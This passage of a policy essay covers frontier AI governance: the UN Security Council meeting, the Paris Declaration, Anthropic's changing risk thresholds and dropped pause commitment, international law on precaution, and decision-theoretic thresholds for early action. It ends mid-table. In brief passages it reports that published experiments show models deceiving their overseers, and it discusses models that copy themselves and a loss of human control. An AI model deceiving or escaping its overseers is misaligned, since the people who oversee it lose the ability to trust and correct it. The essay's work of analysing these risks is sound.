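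Two days later France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Taken literally, this would place the burden of proof on his own company before it develops a system, not just before it releases one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. He also called for licensing, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

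Governments disagreed more than the speakers they had invited. France's foreign minister said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Kratsios, of the United States, rejected a pause, and Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on controls for itself, according to a Chinese report by Shang and Tan (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Since the United States and Russia can each veto a resolution, the Security Council is unlikely to impose international thresholds soon. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails.

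Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The French presidency published the same text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies on the Dutch government's list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and all major Chinese developers are absent from it. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) also lists four civil society organisations and reports that others can still join.

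In Paris, developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in the means to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Other terms are much looser. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories recognised the value of strengthening existing arrangements for incident reports and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

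CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The complaint is fair, because none of these three texts is legally binding and no inspector checks whether the signatories have kept their commitments.

The binding rules are regional or national. The EU's AI Act and laws in California and New York require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. California's law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but they write these frameworks themselves and can change them if they publish their reasons. These laws make companies reveal more about their plans but leave them largely free to set their own thresholds.

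### Companies that judge themselves

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where government agencies usually define acceptable risk and companies must prove that they meet the definition. American nuclear operators, for instance, must show that the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year. AI companies set their own limits, and they mostly look for a loosely defined ability and may then take a loosely defined precaution. There is no theory for predicting AI failures, which may excuse the vagueness but is no reason to let developers decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold.

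Companies also have a financial reason to decide that a model has not crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's original policy, declaring that one had could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic came to see this as a perverse incentive. The company has since added regular public reports on risk, but it still judges its own progress, decides what to redact, and has to have outside experts review the reports only in certain circumstances.

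### Thresholds that move

A developer can also avoid a threshold by changing it. In 2023 Anthropic planned stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 it turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more tests and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the ability, at the level first described, required the stricter safeguards.

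Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has moved several times. In March 2025 the company split it into two levels, the lower of which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model had reached that level, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It dropped the lower level in February 2026 and revised the remaining one in April and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to define in a usable way. Under the July version, the threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress as a whole speeds up dramatically. AI tools doing a great deal of the research would not count if overall progress stayed steady because other sources of progress had slowed.

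Some of these changes are probably improvements, because people learn more about a danger as they get closer to it. But an outsider cannot easily tell an improvement from an excuse when the company making the change benefits from it.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* applies this worry to the whole field. It argues that if people had written tripwires in 2020, they might well have promised to pause once AI systems showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, and no pause followed. The essay concludes that companies should now act as if they had made that promise. But the tripwire might have been a bad one, since models have shown deceptive behaviour in laboratories without causing a catastrophe. The example does support the conclusion that people become used to things that would once have alarmed them, which is a reason to record the threshold and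 the grounds for it before any model gets close.

An international agreement could make it harder to change thresholds for self-serving reasons. States could let an independent body propose changes, and could apply a new threshold only to models whose training had not yet begun. A company would then gain nothing by redefining the danger after seeing its model's test results.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

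Anthropic had committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. It dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments in his Carnegie paper, led the work on the new policy.

Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had approached thresholds without clearly passing them, leaving a "zone of ambiguity". The models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available before such studies could finish. Anthropic had applied the safeguards anyway, but found it hard to persuade others while it was uncertain itself. It added that governments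 had been slow to act, and that some protections needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide.

The other reason was competition. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Any company in a race could make the same argument, each claiming to be more responsible than the rest.

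The change was smaller than it sounds in some respects. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and since its second version the old policy had let the company lower them if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. The new policy still requires delay when Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or when all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments that it cannot yet match. Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, then came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would probably not have kept. They still worry that it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies.

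Anthropic was also one of the 16 companies at Seoul, where it promised to stop if safeguards could not keep risks below its thresholds. Its new policy is hard to reconcile with that promise, although a company that sets its own thresholds can always argue that it has kept its word. Governments could not enforce the promise.

This episode counts against voluntary if-then commitments by single companies. It also weakens a hope that many supporters of evidence-gathering share with Anthropic, which had expected that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Some of the evidence emerged, but it was ambiguous, and nobody else had agreed beforehand to act on it. Governments that set up incident reporting and testing without deciding how they will respond to the results could end up in the same position.

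Making the commitment international would remove Anthropic's complaint that it cannot bind its competitors, but a government that fears a rival has the same reason to break its word as a company does. To address this, each state could promise to stop at the threshold as long as the others do. Anthropic's remaining promises are similarly conditional, and the company admits it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold. States could learn more through inspections and shared test results, but they would have to set those up before any model reached the threshold.

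## What international courts and trade law require when a risk is uncertain

States do not have to prove that a danger is real before they sign a treaty about it. A treaty binds them because they consented to it, and no court will ask whether their evidence was good enough. If every government agreed to ban superintelligence without evidence that it is dangerous, the ban would be lawful. The treaty could also assign the burden of proof, for example by requiring each state to show that any large training run on its territory is safe.

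Legal standards of proof matter when states have not agreed on rules for AI. One state might accuse another of letting a company endanger its citizens, or it might block a foreign AI model and then have to defend the restriction against a trade complaint. A treaty among some countries would not prevent such disputes, because countries outside it would keep their existing rights. No international court has ruled on the dangers of frontier models, so lawyers must reason from cases about air pollution, fishing, paper mills and beef imports.

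### Harm that crosses a border

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and forests. Canada and the United States agreed to submit the dispute to a tribunal assisted by scientific experts. According to UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the tribunal awarded $78,000 in 1938 for damage since 1932. In 1941 it ruled that a state may not let fumes from its territory injure another state if the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. American courts use the same phrase for a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt".

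The tribunal also ordered controls on the smelter to prevent further damage, but it already knew that the fumes had done harm and how they had done it. A state that feared a loss of control over AI could not meet this standard today, because no severe harm of that kind has happened.

In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) acted on much weaker evidence. Australia and New Zealand complained that Japan was catching southern bluefin tuna beyond its agreed quota, under what Japan called an experimental fishing programme. Japan replied that the extra catch would not endanger the stock and would help scientists find out whether it could recover. The tribunal said it could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but by 18 votes to 4 it ordered all three countries to keep to their last agreed quotas unless they agreed otherwise,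 and to count any experimental catch towards those quotas.

AI developers sometimes make an argument like Japan's, that people can learn how dangerous the technology is only by continuing to build it. The tribunal did not forbid the experiment, but it limited the total risk to the stock. Its task was easier than that of a court ruling on AI would be, because all three countries accepted that the stock was at its lowest level ever and had once agreed on quotas. The order was also meant to last only until arbitrators decided the case, and in 2000 they revoked it because they found they had no jurisdiction.

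Argentina later argued that its 1975 river treaty with Uruguay took a precautionary approach, which reversed the burden of proof. Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river between the two countries. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, rejected the argument in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). It held that a precautionary approach might help judges interpret the treaty but did not amount to "a reversal of the burden of proof". Whoever asserts a fact has to prove it, although the other side should hand over any relevant evidence it has. The court found that Uruguay had failed to inform and consult Argentina properly, but not that the one mill in operation had unlawfully polluted the river. Argentina received no compensation.

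An AI treaty meant to put the burden of proof on developers, or on the states that host them, should therefore do so explicitly. A general reference to precaution would probably not be enough. The duty to hand over evidence is also of limited use, because a government has little to hand over if it has never asked its AI companies for their test results.

Less than a year later, ITLOS judges applied precaution to seabed mining. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, had asked what a state must do when it sponsors a private mining company. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the judges answered that the state owes *due diligence*, which means it must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage but does not have to guarantee that none will occur. Riskier activities call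 for more care, so a state must supervise mining more closely than a search for minerals. The duty applies even when the scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

These two rulings are compatible. The accuser still bears the burden of proof, but can meet it by showing that the sponsoring state ignored plausible signs of danger, without having to show that a mine has caused or will cause damage. This would make a great difference for AI, because published experiments already show models deceiving their overseers, though nobody can show that a catastrophe will follow.

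However, the judges were advising on the law of the sea, and most of the duties they described came from a treaty and regulations on seabed mining. For those duties to apply to other states or other subjects, they would need a basis in *customary international law*, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The judges saw only "a trend" towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law.

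### The climate opinion of 2025

The ICJ went further in July 2025, in a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and judges take them seriously as statements of the law. The ICJ confirmed that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that this duty can arise before any harm has occurred. Whether a risk is significant depends on both its probability and its severity, and the higher these are, the more care a state must take. According to a commentary on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, this sliding scale is among the opinion's most significant clarifications. But the court gave no formula for it, so the opinion does not settle how much care a state must take when a harm is improbable but could kill billions of people.

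The court also agreed with ITLOS that precaution is part of due diligence, and said that states should not delay prevention because the science is uncertain. The law professor Caroline Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls the court "unequivocal" on this point. States must also seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk. They must assess the effects of important projects, and sometimes notify and consult other states. Rich states must do more than poor ones. If these duties extended to AI, a government with a frontier developer on its territory could not defend itself by saying it had never looked for the danger.

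It is far from certain that they extend to AI. The court was interpreting a duty to protect the environment, and a system that escaped human control might harm people without polluting anything. The court also called the standard for climate change "stringent" after finding that the risk was "indisputably established", a finding no court could make about loss of control.

The opinion may not help supporters of an AI treaty against countries that refuse to join. Under customary law, states must cooperate to protect the environment, which means making good-faith efforts towards collective action but not necessarily concluding treaties. A state that stays outside the climate treaties and does not cooperate in an equivalent way has the "full burden" of showing that its policies are lawful. This shift in the burden of proof rests on a customary duty that already binds the state and on widely accepted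 treaties that judges can use as a benchmark. AI has no such treaties, and it is unclear whether the customary duty covers it.

### Accusing a state of allowing dangerous training

Suppose a company in state B is about to train a very capable model, and state A thinks B is breaking international law by allowing it. A would have to show the following:

| What A would have to show | Settled law or inference by analogy? |
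|---|---|
| B has accepted the court's jurisdiction | Settled for all subjects |
| B has a duty to prevent this kind of harm abroad | Inference from cases about the environment and the use of territory |
| B knew, or should have known, of a serious risk | Inference; plausible signs of danger might be enough |
| B took less care than a diligent state with its resources would take | Inference; states have no binding global standard for AI |
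| B's failure caused damage, if A wants compensation | Settled in principle, and impossible to show before any damage |

A case against either of the two leading AI powers might fail on jurisdiction alone. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it. The UN General Assembly asked the court for an advisory opinion on climate change, and it could request one on AI without either country's consent.

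If the case went ahead, A would have trouble getting evidence from inside B's territory. The ICJ dealt with a similar problem in 1949, in the *Corfu Channel* case, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. Nobody could prove who had laid the mines. The court inferred that Albania must have known about them, because Albania kept a close watch on the channel. It let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since only Albania could investigate on its own territory. By analogy, A might use satellite images, electricity consumption and chip purchases to show that B knew about a large training run. A would also need test results, or incidents involving earlier models, to show that the run was dangerous.

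A would also have to say what a diligent state would have done. In the climate opinion, the court held that non-binding norms can help define due diligence. If judges took the same view of AI, the Paris Declaration might matter more than its critics expect. A could argue that a responsible government now ensures that developers disclose known risks and can shut their models down. This argument would be stronger if B had signed the declaration. A would have its best chance if B had no system for overseeing AI companies. If B had reviewed the planned run carefully and judged the risk acceptable, A would probably lose, because due diligence concerns a state's conduct and does not require a particular outcome.

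A court might compare AI with cyberattacks instead of pollution, which would weaken A's case. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an international group of legal experts concluded that a state must act once it knows someone is using its territory for a cyber operation with serious effects abroad. They did not find a general duty to monitor networks or prevent such operations in advance. Some governments doubt that even the duty to act is binding. If the court followed the manual, B would have to help stop an escaped model that was attacking A's hospitals, but A could not object to the training run that produced the model.

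*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* instead relies on human rights. It argues that the precautionary principle is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the threat of human extinction. Because the right to life protects a state's own population, this argument applies even if the harm does not cross a border. But it treats precaution as firmer law than the courts have. In 2011 the ITLOS judges saw a trend toward precaution becoming customary international law, and in 2025 the ICJ called it a guiding principle for interpreting other rules. In addition, China has signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty that protects the right to life.

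### Provisional measures under Article 5.7

In trade disputes, the state that takes a precaution is usually the one that has to defend it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which are rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and contaminated food. Under Article 2.2 of the WTO agreement, a country may not maintain such a measure "without sufficient scientific evidence", except as Article 5.7 allows. Article 5.7 permits provisional measures on four conditions, and a country must meet all of them:

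1. **The evidence is insufficient.** Uncertainty alone does not meet this condition. Japan restricted American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease, but lost in 2003 because scientists had studied the disease for many years and found that healthy, mature apples posed a negligible risk. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade cases, held that evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk. Prevost (2005) calls this condition the "trigger" for Article 5.7 and argues that the ruling left precaution almost no role elsewhere in the agreement.
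2. **The measure uses the information available.** A country can act on incomplete studies or on what other governments and international organisations have found, but not on pure speculation.
3. **The country looks for more information.** Japan also required exporters to test their pest treatment separately on each variety of apple, cherry, nectarine and walnut. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body found that Japan had not looked for the information it needed to judge whether separate tests were necessary.
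4. **The country reviews the measure within a reasonable time.** What is reasonable depends on the case. Japan had kept its testing rule without a proper review for about three years, which was too long because the missing information was fairly easy to collect.

The last two conditions stop a government from using its own ignorance as a permanent excuse. However, Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, points out that it is not entirely clear what should follow when a country had good grounds for a measure but then refuses to do the research. If the measure became unlawful, people could lose protection from a real danger because their officials neglected that research.

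### Why the European measures failed

In the 1980s the European Community banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained, and in 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the ban. The Community had evidence that the hormones could cause cancer, but the studies were too general because they did not examine residues in the meat of treated cattle. One expert estimated that of every million women, 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that one of these cases might come from hormone-treated beef. The judges found his estimate insufficient because he had not studied the residues himself.

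The Community regarded its ban as permanent, so it did not rely on Article 5.7 and needed a proper risk assessment. The judges held that a risk assessment need not express the risk as a number and that a government may rely on respected scientists who disagree with the majority. Under rules like these, a government that restricted AI would need research on the specific danger it was trying to prevent, but not a consensus among researchers or a reliable probability of catastrophe.

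After the Community lost, it kept the ban and submitted new evidence, according to teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2006). In 2003 it relabelled the bans on five of the six hormones as provisional. A WTO panel then required a "critical mass" of new evidence before a country could treat a settled question as open again. In 2008 the Appellate Body rejected that test as too strict, but it did not decide whether the provisional bans met the four conditions.

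The Biotech dispute began after the European Community approved no new genetically modified crops between 1999 and 2003, partly because several governments wanted stricter rules first. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained, and in 2006 a panel found that the Community had caused undue delay. It held that incomplete and changing science did not justify putting off every decision, because regulators could have rejected an application or approved it with conditions. Six European governments had also banned crops that the Community had already approved. The panel found that Article 5.7 did not justify these bans because the Community's own scientific committees had assessed the crops, so there was enough evidence to judge the risk. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

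Mercurio and Shao (2010), in *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making*, find that WTO judges have balanced countries' freedom to take precautions against their duties to be open and to avoid discrimination, although the case law has not developed smoothly. The European cases suggest that a government is safest when it decides on each product separately and explains its decision, and that a general pause with no decisions is harder to defend.

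### Blocking a foreign AI model

A state might block a foreign AI model because it fears that people could lose control of it. A dispute over the restriction would probably fall under the WTO's agreement on trade in services, since people mostly use such models over the internet. Article 5.7 would not apply directly, because a model is not a pest, a disease or a contaminant in food. The complaining state would first have to show that the restriction broke an obligation, such as a promise to open the market for computer services. The other state would then have to justify the restriction, perhaps as necessary to protect human life. Judges would ask how much it helped and whether a milder one would work as well. If equally capable domestic models remained on sale, the state would have trouble explaining why only the foreign one was dangerous.

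Article 5.7 could still serve as a guide, but only by analogy. The state could fairly call the evidence on loss of control insufficient, because nobody can yet assess that risk adequately. Its claim would be weaker for a danger that researchers can measure, such as help with hacking, particularly if its own AI safety institute had already tested and cleared the model. The state would also need information about the model in question. After the Hormones case, judges might not accept laboratory results from another company's older system unless the state could explain why they applied to the new one.

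The state would then have to look for better evidence by asking the developer for access and running its own tests. Article 5.7 requires a state only to seek information, so a developer probably could not defeat the restriction by refusing to cooperate. A reasonable time for review might be a few months, because models and the methods for testing them change quickly. If the evidence was still insufficient after the review, the state could keep the restriction.

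Article 5.7 is therefore a good legal model for temporary restrictions that buy time for research. It does not fit a ban that lasts until developers show their systems are safe, because it requires the restricting government to seek the missing evidence. A government could combine the two by paying for safety research while a ban was in force. But a government that banned a model and waited for the developer to prove it safe would be doing roughly what Japan did with imported fruit.

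A government might avoid these questions by invoking national security. The services agreement allows a state to take action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests during a war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel held that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. The United States rejects this and maintains that each state decides for itself when its security is at stake. If the United States is right, another country could block American AI models on security grounds without producing any scientific evidence.

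## How likely the harm must be for early action to pay

The ICJ gave no formula for weighing a harm's probability against its severity. Decision theorists weigh them by comparing the *expected loss* from each choice, which is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

### The simplest threshold

Suppose states are considering a joint measure against loss of control. The decision depends on four quantities:

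- *p*: the probability of catastrophe if states do not act
- *L*: the loss if the catastrophe happens
- *C*: the cost of the measure, which states pay whether or not the danger is real
- *e*: the share of the risk that the measure removes

If states do nothing, their expected cost is *pL*. If they act, they pay *C*, and the remaining risk has an expected cost of (1 − *e*)*pL*. Acting is cheaper when *C* is less than *epL*, which means

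*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

With *C* = 1, *L* = 100 and *e* = 0.2, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 6 per cent should therefore act, even though it thinks catastrophe is unlikely.

These numbers are illustrative, and the threshold is very sensitive to them. If the measure removed only 5 per cent of the risk, the threshold would be 20 per cent. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, it would be 0.5 per cent. An *L* of 100 may well be too low for human extinction, because if *C* were 1 per cent of the world's output for one year, *L* would be only one year's output. But a halt lasting decades could cost much more than 1 per cent of a year's output.

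A measure could also make catastrophe more likely, for instance by driving development into secret laboratories. Then *e* is negative, so no value of *p* would justify the measure, and the greater the danger, the more harm it would do.

### Kaplan's formula for trials

The law professor John Kaplan used the same reasoning in 1968 to work out how sure a jury should be before it convicts. Let *P* be the probability that the defendant is guilty, *D*ᵢ the harm of convicting an innocent person and *D*g the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting has an expected harm of (1 − *P*)*D*ᵢ and acquitting has an expected harm of *PD*g, so the jury should convict only when

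*P* > *D*ᵢ/(*D*ᵢ + *D*g)

If convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the standard of proof is 50 per cent, roughly the civil standard of "more likely than not". If it is ten times as bad, the standard is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

Kaplan's formula can also set the threshold for a treaty. In the example, a false alarm means a loss of 1, the cost of the unnecessary measure. A missed alarm means a net loss of 19, because the measure would have cost 1 and prevented an expected loss of 20. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 19), which is again 5 per cent. It is low because a missed alarm is so much worse than a false one. Someone who wants proof that a catastrophe is more likely than not before states act is in effect treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

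MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* raises the objection that jurors should try to find the truth, not to produce the best consequences. The objection is serious in a criminal trial, because punishing an innocent person is unjust even if it does some good. It is weaker when applied to a limit on training runs, because such a limit does not find anyone guilty.

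A more practical difficulty is that people have to agree on how bad the harms are before they can use the formula. According to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, legal scholars have explored this approach for more than half a century and still disagree significantly about how good or bad each outcome of a trial is. Governments are unlikely to agree more closely on how bad human extinction would be. The formula is still useful for working out what someone must believe to defend a particular standard of proof.

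### Waiting for a warning

So far we have assumed that states must act now or never, but they could instead wait and act only if they get a clear warning. Let *w* be the chance that, if a catastrophe is coming, a clear warning arrives early enough for action to be as effective as it would be now. People disagree about what would count as a clear warning, but we assume for now that states would recognise one and that there are no false warnings.

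If the danger is not real, states that wait pay nothing. If it is real, they have a chance *w* of taking the measure in time, which saves them *eL* − *C*. The expected cost of waiting is therefore *p*[*L* − *w*(*eL* − *C*)], and acting now is better when

*p* > *C*/(*eL*(1 − *w*) + *wC*)

In Kaplan's terms, waiting reduces the loss from a missed alarm because there may be a second chance to act. At *w* = 0.5 that loss falls from 19 to 9.5, so the threshold rises to 1/10.5. The table gives thresholds for measures of different effectiveness, still with *C* = 1 and *L* = 100.

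| Share of the risk removed | No chance of a warning (*w* = 0) | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 20% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| 20 per cent | 5% | 9.5% | 20.8% |
| 50 per cent | 2% | 3.9% | 9.3% |

If a warning were certain, the threshold would be 100 per cent, and nobody would have a reason to act early. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how confident people are that a warning will come. In the middle row, raising *w* from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the threshold from 20.8 to 34.5 per cent.

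Assuming that late action works as well as early action may overstate the case for waiting, since a treaty takes time to negotiate. If late action removed only 10 per cent of the risk instead of 20, the threshold at *w* = 0.5 would be 6.5 per cent, not 9.5. False warnings would also lower the threshold, because states that waited might still adopt an unnecessary measure. But states that wait may learn to design better rules. If late action removed 30 per cent of the risk, the threshold would be about 18 per cent.

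States can also pay to improve their chance of a warning, for example through testing and incident reports. Suppose *p* is 5 per cent and *w* is 0.5, so waiting is better than adopting the strict measure. Raising *w* to 0.8 would cut the expected cost of waiting by 0.05 × 0.3 × 19, or about 0.29, so better monitoring would be worth more than a quarter of what the strict measure costs. It would also raise how likely the harm must be to justify adopting the strict measure immediately, so advocates of a ban and advocates of evidence-gathering are partly competing.

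### Decisions that are hard to undo

Economists worked out a related argument for environmental decisions. In 1974, Claude Henry and, separately, Arrow and Fisher in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* found that the chance to learn more before making an irreversible choice has a value of its own. The OECD defines this *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

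Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam worth 60. The valley in its natural state is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or nothing, so its average value is 50. If the government had to make a permanent decision today, it should build the dam. But if it will know the valley's value in ten years, it can wait, then keep the valley if it is worth 100 and build the dam if it is worth nothing. Waiting yields 80 on average, so it is better than building now as long as the delay costs less than 20.

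Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares research on option value with the theory of business investment, in which a firm may do better to postpone building a factory that it could not resell. A sceptic can compare an AI treaty to the factory, while an advocate can compare the loss of control to the flooded valley. Both comparisons can be right because, as the OECD notes, both the costs of a policy and the damage it is meant to prevent may be irreversible.

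Option value therefore favours acting early against harms that are hard to reverse and delaying rules that are hard to repeal. A permanent loss of control is about as irreversible as a harm can be, but some rules are much easier to repeal than others. If states could recognise a false alarm early and repeal the measure after incurring only a fifth of its cost, the threshold in the first example would fall from 5 to about 1 per cent. If the measure were so entrenched that a false alarm cost 3 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 14 per cent. An expiry date therefore makes a measure easier to justify. MIRI's draft treaty is harder to justify because either the United States or China could block any relaxation of its limits.

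Delay also has no option value unless states learn something in time to use it. In the valley example, the information comes without anyone having to seek it, but governments would have to get much of what they need from AI developers.

### Losses without limit

All these calculations assume a single known *L*. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) examines the case where the size of the loss is unknown. There is little evidence about unprecedented disasters, so even someone who learns from every new observation cannot put narrow bounds on the damage. The distribution of losses then has a *fat tail*, meaning that very large losses remain more probable than they would be under a bell curve.

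Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If each tenfold larger loss were a hundred times less likely, the possibilities would add 1, then 0.1, then 0.01, and so on, for a total of about 1.1. In Weitzman's "dismal theorem", the expected loss is infinite in the same way as in the first case. The threshold *C*/(*eL*) then falls to zero, and any measure that reduces the risk at all is worth taking, whatever it costs.

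The economist William Nordhaus pointed out that an infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure as well as fat tails. He also thought Weitzman's assumptions had absurd consequences. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* reports his calculation that they would commit the world to spending $10 trillion to avoid a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid impact. Humanity was then spending perhaps $4 million a year on finding and tracking dangerous asteroids. Actual spending is weak evidence of what people ought to spend, but the $10 trillion is hard to defend because it would imply a loss of 10²⁴ dollars, billions of times the world's annual output.

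Weitzman, who answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), did not want governments to spend unlimited sums. Capping the loss removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on the cap. In the example above, the expected loss is 3 with a cap of 1,000 and 6 with a cap of a million, and there may be no evidence for which cap is right. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the particular way he had expressed them. Nordhaus's criticism does not refute the simple idea that when the worst outcomes are poorly understood, assumptions about them can dominate the calculation.

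For AI, the equivalent of the cap is a moral judgement about whose lives to count. *L* is limited if it counts only people alive today, but if it also counts everyone who might live over the next million years, it becomes so large that a tiny probability of extinction would justify an enormous sacrifice.

### Pascal's mugging

Critics compare this kind of argument to a mugging. In a 2009 story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with a much larger reward. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying. But however small a probability Pascal assigns to the promise being kept, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile. Advocates of a treaty could likewise make it look worthwhile, however unlikely the harm, by naming a larger *L*.

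Philosophers have proposed several ways for Pascal to keep his wallet:

- He can put an upper limit on how much any outcome matters. But then, beyond some point, saving more lives counts for almost nothing.
- He can become more doubtful as the promise grows, since few people are in a position to deliver astronomical rewards. This works well against strangers, but an estimate of AI risk does not depend on trusting one person's promise.
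- He can ignore all probabilities below some level, such as 1 in a million. But a developer could then divide a dangerous project into 10,000 steps that each carried a risk of 1 in a million. It could ignore every step, although the whole project would have about a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster.
- He can notice that other tiny chances point the other way. Perhaps giving up the wallet will somehow prevent an even greater reward. Likewise, a halt to AI might delay a technology that would have saved humanity from a pandemic.

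The last reply is effective against anyone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in a trillion but wants a ban anyway, because at such odds nobody could tell whether the ban would raise or lower the total risk of extinction. It is much less effective against someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent, since people buy insurance and build flood defences against less likely disasters. The first example also did not rely on an astronomical loss, only one 100 times the cost of acting. Whether the case for early action is a mugging therefore depends on how large *p* is.

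### What experts estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor think these probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Anyone who uses them needs to know which outcome each one is for, because the outcomes range from a very expensive cyberattack to human extinction.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, asking different groups different questions about extinction. They also report on a 2022 tournament in which specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent prediction records, estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question was about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years. The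 panel answered it once assuming that in 2030 AI remains a capable assistant ("slow progress") and once assuming that it matches or surpasses the best humans ("rapid progress").

The most detailed study is a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks, but each rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each of these, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

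| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate | Spread or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
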